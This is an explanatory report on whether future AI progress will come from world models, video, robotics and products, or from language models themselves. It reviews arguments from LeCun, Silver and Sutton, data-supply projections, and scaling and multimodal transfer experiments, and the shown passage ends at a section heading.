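# Where AI capability progress will come from next: other modalities, products, or language models themselves

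## The question, its terms and how progress is measured

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most public argument about the pace of AI has been about them. Some forecasters expect language models to level off. They expect the next gains to come from systems that work with images, sound, video, games, robots or extended reality (virtual and augmented reality headsets and glasses), or from better products built on language models that no longer change much. Others expect language models to keep improving and to take over those other fields.

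### Terms

A language model is a model that developers train mainly to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter is using one. A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, audio, video or robot actions. A voice message and its transcript, for example, contain the same words in two modalities. A multimodal model handles several modalities at once, so a person can photograph the error code on a washing machine and ask in writing what to do about it. A leading chatbot is usually both a language model and a multimodal model, since the first term describes the bulk of its training and the second describes its inputs and outputs.

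A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to actions. People do this effortlessly when they see a glass at the edge of a table and know what an elbow will do to it. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of outside reality and of its own possible actions, and so can try out alternatives in advance. A software example is the startup Overworld, which builds video game worlds that adapt as a character walks through them (ABC News, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, 2026).

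Chang (2026), in *What are AI ‘world models’*, found little consensus on what a world model should look like. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains, in 蒋's account, that the phrase has come to stand for everything present AI systems lack. The lack of an agreed definition affects what counts as evidence. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, wants something that lets an agent (a system that acts over several steps toward a goal) "predict the consequences of its own actions". A video generator that only turns a written request into a clip falls outside this definition because it has no actions whose consequences it could predict. Yet OpenAI, in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), presented its video generator Sora as work on "world simulation".

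A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a control loop. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this code writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the familiar examples of Claude Code and Codex, which programmers use to have a model edit files and run commands. The definition of a harness is also unsettled, according to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* counts all code and configuration outside the model, while *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires an agent loop and control mechanisms. Two studies of how much "the harness" adds may therefore have measured different things.

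The product layer is everything built on top of a trained model: the harness, the interface, the data connections and the workflow. For example, an email program with a "draft a reply" button might look up the earlier correspondence and the user's calendar before it calls the model. Its maker can replace the model or improve the rest of the program independently.

### Three rival answers

One camp expects another modality to replace language as the source of gains. Its best-known members are LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, founder of the startup World Labs. According to ABC News, Li argues that language models learn the statistical structure of text, whereas world models learn the statistical structure of space and time, including how objects respond to force. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of picking up a coffee mug, which involves the geometry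 of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup. Hebert considers this much more complex than predicting the next word. Li and LeCun run companies in the field they recommend, so their confidence alone is weak evidence for their view.

The product view holds that language models have more or less settled and that the remaining gains lie in what people build on them. Louis Castricato, who gave up a doctorate on language models to found Overworld, shares the premise but moved to world models instead of products: "Now it's just applications." *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) offers better support for the product view. It reviews techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Most of them raised benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would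 (compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Preparing a model to use them typically cost under 1% of the original training.

Some of that belongs to the language model rather than the product layer, however, because Davidson and colleagues include fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that changes the model's weights (the internal numbers that training sets). The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), is ambiguous in the same way when it says that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. A laboratory that retrains its model to reason better has improved the language model, whereas a customer who writes better software around an unchanged model has improved the product layer.

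On the absorption view, language models keep improving and absorb the other modalities. OpenAI moved toward this position during 2026. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the company's researchers began the year expecting to build robotics on video models such as Sora. They then found that they could apply general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, directly to robots, and the company moved its robotics staff into its general research and product groups. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, reads the move as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". However, this explanation for the reorganization comes from OpenAI itself, which was under pressure to cut costs, and the models' reported performance covers only some robotic tasks.

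The absorption view and the other-modality view can be hard to tell apart, because a multimodal model may learn from text and video together. If such a model becomes a good robot controller, one side will credit the language model and the other will credit the video. The way to distinguish them is to test for transfer, meaning a gain in one modality or task that comes from training on another. If leaving the video out of training makes the model worse at planning or physics, then video was a source of the progress. Otherwise, the language model's existing abilities were only applied to a new use.

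### Four meanings of "drive progress"

Forecasters who agree on all these terms can still misunderstand each other, because "drive progress" has at least four meanings. It can mean that a modality improves fast by its own standards, that training on it improves general ability, that it takes a growing share of the industry's compute and money, or that it becomes more useful to people. Video generation shows that a modality can progress much more in some of these senses than in others.

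Video models have improved very fast by the standards of their own field. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave two generations of Google's Veo model a picture of a maze and asked for a video of a circle moving to the exit. On five-by-five mazes, with ten tries allowed, Veo 2 succeeded on 14% and Veo 3 on 78%. Google released the two models within roughly half a year of each other. Competitors have moved just as fast. OpenAI introduced Sora 2 as its flagship video model in September 2025, and by the spring of 2026 its Pro version ranked 19th on one text-to-video leaderboard, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

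Spillover is much less certain. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that systems able to simulate the world would be "critical" for training AI that deeply understands physical reality, but a year later its general-purpose models were running robots without Sora's successors. This removes what looked like the leading example of spillover, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's earlier belief, since those models were built for vision as well as language. Some results that resemble spillover show only that a model can do a wide range of visual tasks. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) showed that two current video models improve at tasks when the prompt contains worked examples. This ability, in-context learning, needs no change to the weights, and it was a milestone for language models too. But the tasks were visual, such as estimating depth or tracking a person's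 joints, and on a set of 50 visual reasoning tasks the examples helped only slightly. The experiment did not test whether video training makes a model better at law or algebra.

OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026 and set September 24 as the end of access for outside software, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Sora had been using significant compute during an industry-wide shortage, Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and CBS News, in *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, quotes a spokesperson who cited growing demand for compute. Meanwhile, Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the video generator Kling, plans RMB26 billion in capital spending for 2026, up from about RMB11 billion the year before, mostly for computing for Kling and other large models, according to the business site 每经网 in *快手三季报B面* (2026).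 Kling's revenue passed RMB850 million in the second quarter, up more than 200% on the year, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026). These figures show that spending on video is growing at one firm, but not whether video's share of all AI spending is growing, since that depends on how fast everything else grows.

Usefulness depends on the user. The Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%. Professionals have been steadier customers. *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (第一财经, 2026) describes the use of Kling in animated film production and in planning film scenes, and reports that AI has lowered the cost of making some short serial dramas. The number of such dramas active on Kuaishou's platform each day rose by more than 350% between January and September, though AI was probably not the only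 reason. OpenAI announced in March that it would close Sora, but by October *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* (The Information) described a "quiet renaissance" in video AI, and *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* (The Information) reported that OpenAI was reconsidering its exit. Both reports suggest that the planned closure was not proof that video was a dead end.

### Measures

The most common measure is the benchmark score, a model's mark on a fixed set of test problems. Scores are easy to collect but hard to compare across benchmarks because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, a gain of five percentage points on one benchmark may reflect a bigger improvement in ability than the same gain on another.

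The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The International AI Safety Report says that coding agents could reliably do some half-hour tasks in early 2026, up from under ten minutes a year before. Newer models can do much longer tasks. "Reliably" implies a success rate higher than 50%, and horizons measured at different success rates aren't directly comparable.

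A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its size, training data or compute grows. It lets a developer estimate a large model's error from small training runs, but it doesn't predict how much a given drop in error will improve the model's ability to do useful work.

Compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement made after training as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the improvement, and a model without it would need an estimated compute *C′* to reach that score, the gain is *C′/C*. Davidson and colleagues apply this to Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights) taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On benchmarks of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about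 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was above 20. A gain of 20 on arithmetic is worth far less than a model trained with 20 times the compute, because a calculator does not help with everything. The measure is also relative to a family of models, so it is poorly suited to comparing a gain in video with a gain in text.

### What could cause a shift

Data supply has the longest record of any factor. Shao writes that OpenAI wound down an earlier robotics team in 2020, and that OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba later named the shortage of robot data as one reason. Text was abundant, so the company focused on it. A shortage of new text, or a large fleet of robots recording what they do, would weaken the case for favoring text over robotics.

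Ease of checking matters because developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. When a computer can check the results, the model can practice with little human effort. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues review, models write coding puzzles and solutions, software tests the solutions, and the model trains on the ones that work. Visual tasks vary in how easily they can be checked. Wiedemer and colleagues could verify a path through a maze automatically but needed three human raters to judge edited images.

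A product needs enough demand to justify the cost of its computation, and Sora had high costs and weak demand. Cheaper computation would most help products that people already want to use but that cost too much to run. Hardware constrains some modalities more than others. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, but extended reality requires a headset and robotics requires a robot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is aiming for a first public demonstration of the company's humanoid robot in 2027.

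Law restricts images, voices and video most, because they can reproduce a real face or a studio's characters. Sora alarmed Hollywood and raised concern about deepfakes, as AP reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). OpenAI negotiated a license for more than 200 Disney characters, but the deal collapsed when OpenAI decided to close the app. Companies' own precautions can also be restrictive. Hochlehnert and colleagues had to blur the faces in their test clips because one video model's filter rejected the originals.

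### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments can show that a limit exists under stated assumptions, for example that some fact about the physical world cannot be inferred from text alone. They rarely show how close present systems are to the limit, or whether a developer can get around it by giving the system a camera or a tool.

The best evidence on causes comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers train two models that differ in one respect, such as whether the data included images, and compare them. Because training is expensive, these models are usually far smaller than the leading ones, and an effect may grow or vanish with scale. Researchers can test finished commercial models at full size, but they can't isolate the effect of a single difference. When Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo, a language model inside Google's service was rewriting their prompts,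 and they thought it likely that some solutions, such as those to Sudoku puzzles, came from that language model. For the mazes, they checked that a language model alone could not reliably find the path from the picture.

Benchmark trends show how fast scores have risen. Extrapolating them assumes that whatever raised scores in the past will continue to do so, which is what the three camps disagree about. Deployed products show what people will use and pay for, but a product can fail because of price, fashion or law even while its underlying model improves.

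Surveys and forecasting panels record what informed people expect, and can reflect considerations that no benchmark covers. Their usefulness depends on how accurate the forecasters have been and how the question is worded, since a respondent asked whether video will "drive progress" may understand the phrase in any of the four senses.

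## Theoretical arguments about the limits of learning from text

The best-known argument that language models must level off is that text leaves out much of what people know. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) argued that much of human common sense appears in no text because people acquire it by dealing with the physical world. Infants learn within months that hidden objects still exist and that unsupported ones fall, and hardly anyone writes this down. An adolescent can later learn to drive in about 20 hours, partly because they already know that a car will skid if it enters a bend too fast. A self-driving system without that background may need thousands of trials to learn this.

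LeCun also wrote in 2022 that language models could reason only in very limited ways and that giving them a goal on the fly was essentially impossible. Neither objection has lasted. Users now set goals in a prompt, and LeCun now bases his case on the physical world. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI that could write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad still couldn't clear a dinner table.

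### The bandwidth argument

LeCun supports that case with a calculation. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibers between them, and he assumes that each carries about one byte a second, or 2 megabytes a second in all:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes

He assumes a typical language model is trained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) at three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read it all. On these figures, the child has taken in slightly more data through the eyes alone than the model has in training.

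The result depends heavily on the inputs. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version that gave the child 50 times as much data as the largest language models. In that version, LeCun assumed ten bytes a second per fiber and a training set of 10¹³ tokens, which he took to be nearly all the good public text on the internet. He has since tripled the number of tokens and cut the rate per fiber to one byte a second, and the gap has almost closed. Some estimates of what the optic nerves carry are lower still. If they carried one megabit a second instead of the 16 that LeCun now assumes, the child's total would be about a twelfth of the language model's.

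Critics also reply that vision is highly redundant. A child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 7 gigabytes by LeCun's count and learns very little. LeCun answers, according to Le's notes, that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. This method hides part of the data and trains a model to predict it from the rest, which works only if the parts depend on each other. He is right, but redundancy also means that the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

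Text is human experience that people have compressed before the model sees it. The sentence "Glass breaks when dropped" takes 25 bytes and sums up more broken glasses than most children will ever see. Those bytes may be more useful than hours of video for answering a question about glass, but they are almost useless for picking up a glass without crushing it.

People who are blind from birth are a harder case for LeCun because they receive none of the data in his total, yet they learn to speak and reason normally. General reasoning therefore can't depend on vision. But blind people don't learn from words alone, since they also handle objects and move around. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) cites a study of children born blind who later gained sight and quickly learned to match shapes they saw to shapes they knew by touch. Touch had apparently taught them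 much of what vision teaches other children. The example is evidence against the importance of video, but physical experience could still be important.

Evidence from blind children also helps explain why children need so little language. *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates that a child hears at most 105 million words by age four, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The typical language model LeCun describes trains on nearly 200,000 times as many. Blind children learn to talk too, so the difference is probably due more to a better way of learning, some of it inherited, than to sight.

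More video alone doesn't seem to close the gap either. V-JEPA 2, a video model by members of LeCun's team, was trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake. Yet LeCun said in April 2026 that no robot came close to a ten-year-old at household tasks.

### Predicting abstractions instead of pixels

LeCun's explanation is that most models learn from video in the wrong way. A language model deals with uncertainty by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. A video model can't do the same for every possible next frame because there are too many possible images. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his example of a camera panning across a room. The earlier frames don't show what will come into view, so a model that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

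He proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which does not predict the pixels at all. One encoder turns the present clip *x* into a list of numbers *s*ₓ that describes it, and another turns the clip that follows, *y*, into a description *s*ᵧ. A predictor then tries to get from the first description to the second. Training reduces the error

*E*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *D*(*s*ᵧ, Pred(*s*ₓ, *z*))

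where *D* is a measure of distance and *z* stands for whatever the present leaves open. If a car is coming to a fork in the road, *s*ₓ might contain its position and speed, and *z* whether it turns left or right. The trees beside the road can drop out of both descriptions.

Developers must rule out a trivial solution in which both encoders give every clip the same description, so the error is zero but the model has learned nothing. LeCun proposes adding terms to the training objective that make each description as informative as possible about its clip, while keeping the information in *z* to a minimum. He would then stack several such models, so that a lower one predicts the car's path over the next few seconds and a higher one predicts roughly when it will arrive. To plan, the system would try out sequences of actions in the model and pick the one with the lowest predicted cost.

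The objection to generating pixels was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Current video generators produce sharp pictures because they sample one plausible future instead of averaging all of them, and Google's Veo 3 solved most of the mazes that Wiedemer and colleagues gave it. LeCun still maintains that generative models built on tokens do not work for this kind of data. A better argument for his approach is efficiency. A robot predicting where a cup will be in two seconds gains nothing from getting the pattern of the carpet right, and a model that ignores the carpet can use its capacity for the cup. Experiments are needed to measure how much capacity this saves.

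### The supply of text

Running out of text could also hold back language models. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the stock of public human-written text with the growth of training sets. The paper's 2024 revision estimates that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, based on about 250 billion web pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each. It assumes that only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to use, but that training on the same text several times can make it worth up to five times as much. This leaves the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

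The largest training sets at the time held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that trend continued, developers would use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median projection of 2028. They would run out about a year earlier if they trained smaller models on extra text, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run.

The first of those years is now almost over. LeCun's figure of 30 trillion tokens for a typical model in 2026 is about a thirteenth of the usable stock and well below the trend, which would give nearly 60 trillion. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets, so this is only weak evidence that the shortage will come late.

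Villalobos and colleagues thought that there was too little video to make up for a shortage of text. They put the web's images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion. At 2.4-fold growth, adding all of this to the text of the indexed web would postpone the shortage by less than two years. Video seems far more plentiful in LeCun's lecture. By his figures, people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every 30 minutes, which is as many hours as a small child has been awake in its life. The disagreement comes largely from the units. The number of tokens in a video depends on how coarsely a model divides the picture, whereas LeCun counts every byte that passes through the optic nerve.

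Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, has done more to weaken the projection. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day by 2024, so the problem was quality rather than quantity. Villalobos and colleagues cited experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own output became more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text helped. Training on synthetic data worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the output.

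Reinforcement learning uses that advantage on a large scale. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The stock of human text no longer limits skills like this. It matters more for writing eulogies or giving political advice, because no program can reliably tell good examples from bad ones. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to overcome the shortage through synthetic data, other kinds of data, and training methods that learn more from the same text.

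### Experience as the next source of data

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They draw on cases like AlphaProof to argue more broadly that a model trained on human writing can become competent at most things people do but will rarely far surpass people, because the writing doesn't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. A fixed method of generating synthetic data doesn't solve this, since the model soon outgrows it. Data from an agent's own actions keeps improving, because a more capable agent can attempt harder things.

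The source of the reward is central to Silver and Sutton's proposal. At present, an expert might rate a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, so the assistant can't learn to give better advice than the expert can recognize. Silver and Sutton would instead reward the assistant based on changes in the user's resting heart rate and sleep over the following months. To illustrate the problem, they describe a model trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. Experiments could have corrected that explanation, but more writing from the same period would not have.

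According to this theory, the next source of progress is interaction, and the modality is secondary. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton criticizes models trained on human images for the same reason as models trained on human text. A coding agent, by contrast, can learn from experience through text alone, by running its program and reading the error message. The theory is therefore compatible with the absorption view if the agents are built on language models.

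LeCun draws nearly the opposite conclusion and advises his colleagues to abandon reinforcement learning for most purposes. A reward is a single number, so an agent needs many attempts to learn much from it, and attempts in the physical world are slow and sometimes dangerous. He wants systems to learn mostly by watching, to plan with a world model, and to use reinforcement learning only when a plan's outcome differs from the model's prediction. Silver and Sutton also want agents to have world models, but they disagree with LeCun about how much an agent can learn before it acts.

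So far Silver and Sutton have the better evidence where attempts are quick and the results are clear. AlphaProof could try millions of proofs because software checked each one conclusively. A resting heart rate, by contrast, takes weeks to change and has many causes. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved beyond games and simulators to open-ended problems, but they think agents that can use computers as people do will now make this possible. Silver has left Google DeepMind to try, and the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) puts his new company's seed funding at around a billion dollars, about as much as The Next Web reports for LeCun's company.

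### Whether text and images lead to the same representation

LeCun's argument would be much weaker if models trained only on text came to represent the world in the same way as models trained only on images. Huh and colleagues propose that this is happening. They call the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event.

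Their mathematical argument starts from an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Certain models learn by telling observations that occur close together from observations that don't. In such a model, the similarity between the representations of *a* and *b* comes to match their pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant:

*K*(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

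This is high when *a* and *b* occur together more often than chance would predict. Because pictures and descriptions correspond one to one, the probabilities are the same for both, so a vision model and a language model arrive at the same *K*. In a real example, models that have only read about colors arrange them roughly as people perceive them.

To test the hypothesis on full-sized models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each paired with a caption. For each pair, a vision model found the ten most similar images and a language model found the ten most similar captions. The score is the share of pairs that appear on both lists. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means the lists shared fewer than two of their ten entries on average. Chance would give about a tenth of one entry. The researchers left open whether this agreement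 was strong or weak.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that its assumption of a one-to-one match between images and text is false. No description fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw a belief in freedom of speech. More detailed captions raised the alignment score between vision and language models, which suggested that some of the disagreement came from thin descriptions.

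Later work has weakened this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. They shuffled the pairs of images and captions to measure what score would arise by chance, then corrected for it. After the correction, the apparent convergence in overall layout largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbors remained.

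Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that vision and language models agree only coarsely about which items are neighbors. When they searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models within one modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, both models may match a photograph of a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same type of car. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbors, agreement stayed steady at every collection size, so the two kinds of model do share broad categories. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, which makes it less likely that fuller descriptions would close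 the gap.

These results support a weaker version of LeCun's claim. Text seems to be a good source of information about what kinds of things exist, but a poorer one for visual details such as pose, which matter more for controlling a robot's hand than for running a chatbot. However, Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that networks can organize information differently and still behave alike. Huh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a single linear mapping (multiplication by one table of learned numbers) connected a vision model to a language model well enough to answer questions about pictures. If such a simple connection is enough, developers can add vision to a language model without starting over, as the absorption view predicts.

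### What theory alone cannot settle

Part of the dispute is over what "world model" means. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, quoted in *'world model' in AI*, holds that text is a projection of the world and that a network trained to predict it learns a world model. LeCun thinks that language models lack a proper one. Melanie Mitchell complains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that the term has no settled meaning, and LeCun's own usage supports her. In 2022 he called a world model a kind of "simulator" of the relevant aspects of the world, but in 2026 he listed world simulators among the things world models should not be. Huh and colleagues use the term for a probability distribution over events, which does not include the actions that LeCun's definition requires.

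Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, concluded that there was no strong evidence yet for abstract world models in language models. Networks trained on a single narrow domain, such as chess or the board game Othello, show some signs of a world model, but they may be relying on many rules of thumb instead. She suggests asking which questions a world model should be able to answer and how easily an agent should get the answers from it, which would give both sides something to test.

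Even with a shared definition, researchers would not know how much other kinds of data would add to text. LeCun's point about unwritten common sense applies most directly to models that have seen only text, and the leading models also take in images. His argument doesn't establish how much video they would also need, or whether a robot's own attempts would teach them faster. Huh and colleagues reason that if modalities share a representation, there must be an exchange rate between them, so that a pixel is worth a certain number of words for training a language model. Their theory doesn't specify the rate. If a pixel is worth too few words, training on video would waste compute even if video contained everything that text leaves out.

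## Scaling and transfer experiments across text, images, video and speech

Experiments can measure some of what theory leaves open, including how quickly models improve at predicting different kinds of data as training grows, and how much training on one kind helps them predict another.

### The scaling formula

A language model's loss is its average error when it predicts the next token. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. The same measure works for pictures, video and speech once software has turned them into tokens. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, described how loss falls with training compute:

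*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + (*C*₀ / *C*)ᵅ

Here *C* is the training compute. *L*∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however long the model trains because some of the data is unpredictable, such as which way a tossed coin in a video will land. The other term is the reducible loss, which more training can remove. The constant *C*₀ sets its starting level, and the exponent *α* sets how fast it falls.

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/*α*) times as much compute, which is about 140 times as much for an exponent *α* of 0.14 and 1,024 times as much for an exponent of 0.10. An exponent that is smaller by less than a third therefore requires about seven times as much compute for the same halving. A second halving multiplies the compute by the same factor, for a total of about 20,000 times the original compute in the first case and a million times in the second.

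### Images and video

Henighan and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know whether the smooth improvement of language models was peculiar to text. They trained the same type of network on 100 million web images, about 100 hours of web video, captioned images and mathematics problems. The formula fitted all of them, with these exponents for images and video:

| Data | Exponent *α* | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
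|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | about 40 times |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | about 75 times |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | about 1,000 times |
| Video, 64 × 64 pixels, 16 frames | 0.14 | about 140 times |

The first three rows are for the same pictures at different resolutions. An exponent therefore depends partly on how researchers encode the data, and a different encoding can change how modalities rank by exponent.

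For text, Henighan and colleagues quoted an exponent of 0.048 from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. This isn't comparable with the much higher figure for video because the researchers couldn't estimate the irreducible loss of text. The text exponent therefore describes the total loss, including the part that no model can remove. The study showed that scaling worked outside text, but not that video would improve faster.

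### Speech

Speech contains the same sentences as text, along with voices, accents and pauses, so it allows a more direct comparison. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained more than 50 models, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, on 160,000 hours of English audio without transcripts. Nearly half of the audio was synthetic. For comparison, they tested existing text models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

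One test checked whether a model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Scores rose as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. A tenfold increase in compute therefore raised a text model's score by about 16%, while a speech model needed about a 1,400-fold increase for the same gain. The gap was smaller on other tests. To match what text models gained from a tenfold increase, speech models needed about a 500-fold increase on choosing a sensible ending for a story and about a 36-fold increase on staying on topic.

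Speech takes many tokens to represent a small amount of language, so the speech models could take in only about a dozen sentences at once, which makes it hard to learn what makes a story coherent. Cuervo and Marxer thought their projections were optimistic for speech because scores level off as they approach their maximum. They also thought that more efficiently trained text models would have widened the gap between speech and text. Their best speech model scored 61% on grammar, where guessing gives 50%, and the largest text model scored 80%.

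These results suggest that training on audio alone is an inefficient way for a model to learn language. Developers could still build voice products by starting from a model that has already learned language from text.

### When two modalities compete

A model that learns from two kinds of data has to fit both into the same weights. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, studied the cost of this in more than 250 experiments. They used seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech, images and molecules, and fitted their formulas to models with 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, they proposed

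*L* = (*L*₁ + *L*₂) / 2 − *S* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

*L*₁ and *L*₂ are the losses of two separate models, each trained on one kind of data. *S* is the most that training on both kinds together can reduce the loss. The last two terms are the increase in loss from sharing a model. One shrinks as the number of parameters *N* grows, and the other as the number of training tokens *D* grows. The constants *A* and *B* and the exponents differ between pairs of data types.

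If *S* is larger than the two sharing penalties combined, the joint model beats the average of the separate ones and the modalities help each other; if it is smaller, they compete. For example, if *S* is 0.10, a small model with combined penalties of 0.25 ends up 0.15 worse than the separate models, while a large one with combined penalties of 0.06 ends up 0.04 better.

For speech and text, the fitted formula put the break-even point at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it beat the separate models. Smaller models sometimes seemed to improve on one modality at a time. In a run with 2.7 billion parameters, the error on speech stopped falling for about 15,000 training steps while the overall average kept improving.

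The successful prediction is good evidence for one pair of modalities. The formula is less informative about whether other pairs will eventually help each other, because it partly assumes the answer. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the formula treats the benefit of combining modalities as a constant. The harm shrinks toward zero with scale, so the formula predicts synergy at some size for any pair with a positive *S*. The result is also an average over both modalities, so a joint model could beat the separate ones entirely through better predictions of speech. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that training on speech improves a model's text.

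### Training on text and images from the start

Many developers add vision to a finished language model. A native multimodal model instead trains on all its modalities from the beginning. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models that take in text and images and produce text. Most had between 300 million and 4 billion active parameters. The loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as GPT-3's, with an exponent of 0.049 compared with 0.048 for GPT-3.

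The close match comes partly from averaging. The exponent was 0.061 for image captions but 0.042 for plain text, which made up only a tenth of the usual training mixture. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) likewise notes that Shukor and colleagues model the training objective as a single combined loss. Shukor and colleagues' models also produced only text, so their study does not show how fast image generation improves.

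Later work corrected some of the earlier advice on how to spend compute. Henighan and colleagues had concluded that the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.7 for every modality, so most extra compute should go into bigger models. Shukor and colleagues found an exponent of 0.53, and Cuervo and Marxer found about 0.5, so developers should increase model size and training data at about the same rate.

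Shukor and colleagues also measured the value of starting from a language model. They took a billion-parameter language model already trained on over 2 trillion tokens, continued its training on text and images, and compared it with a model trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion tokens, but could need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mixed text with pictures.

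*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan et al., 2026) extended this work to models that also generate images. LeCun was one of the project's senior researchers. The optimal amount of training data grew as compute to the power 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. At these rates, a model with a trillion parameters would need 51 times as much visual data per unit of text as a model with a billion. The exponents were closer, at 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision, when the researchers used a mixture of experts, a network that runs only some of its parts for each token.

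This is a long extrapolation from much smaller models. If it holds, vision will need a growing share of the training data even if it adds nothing to a model's reasoning.

### Do images and video improve text ability?

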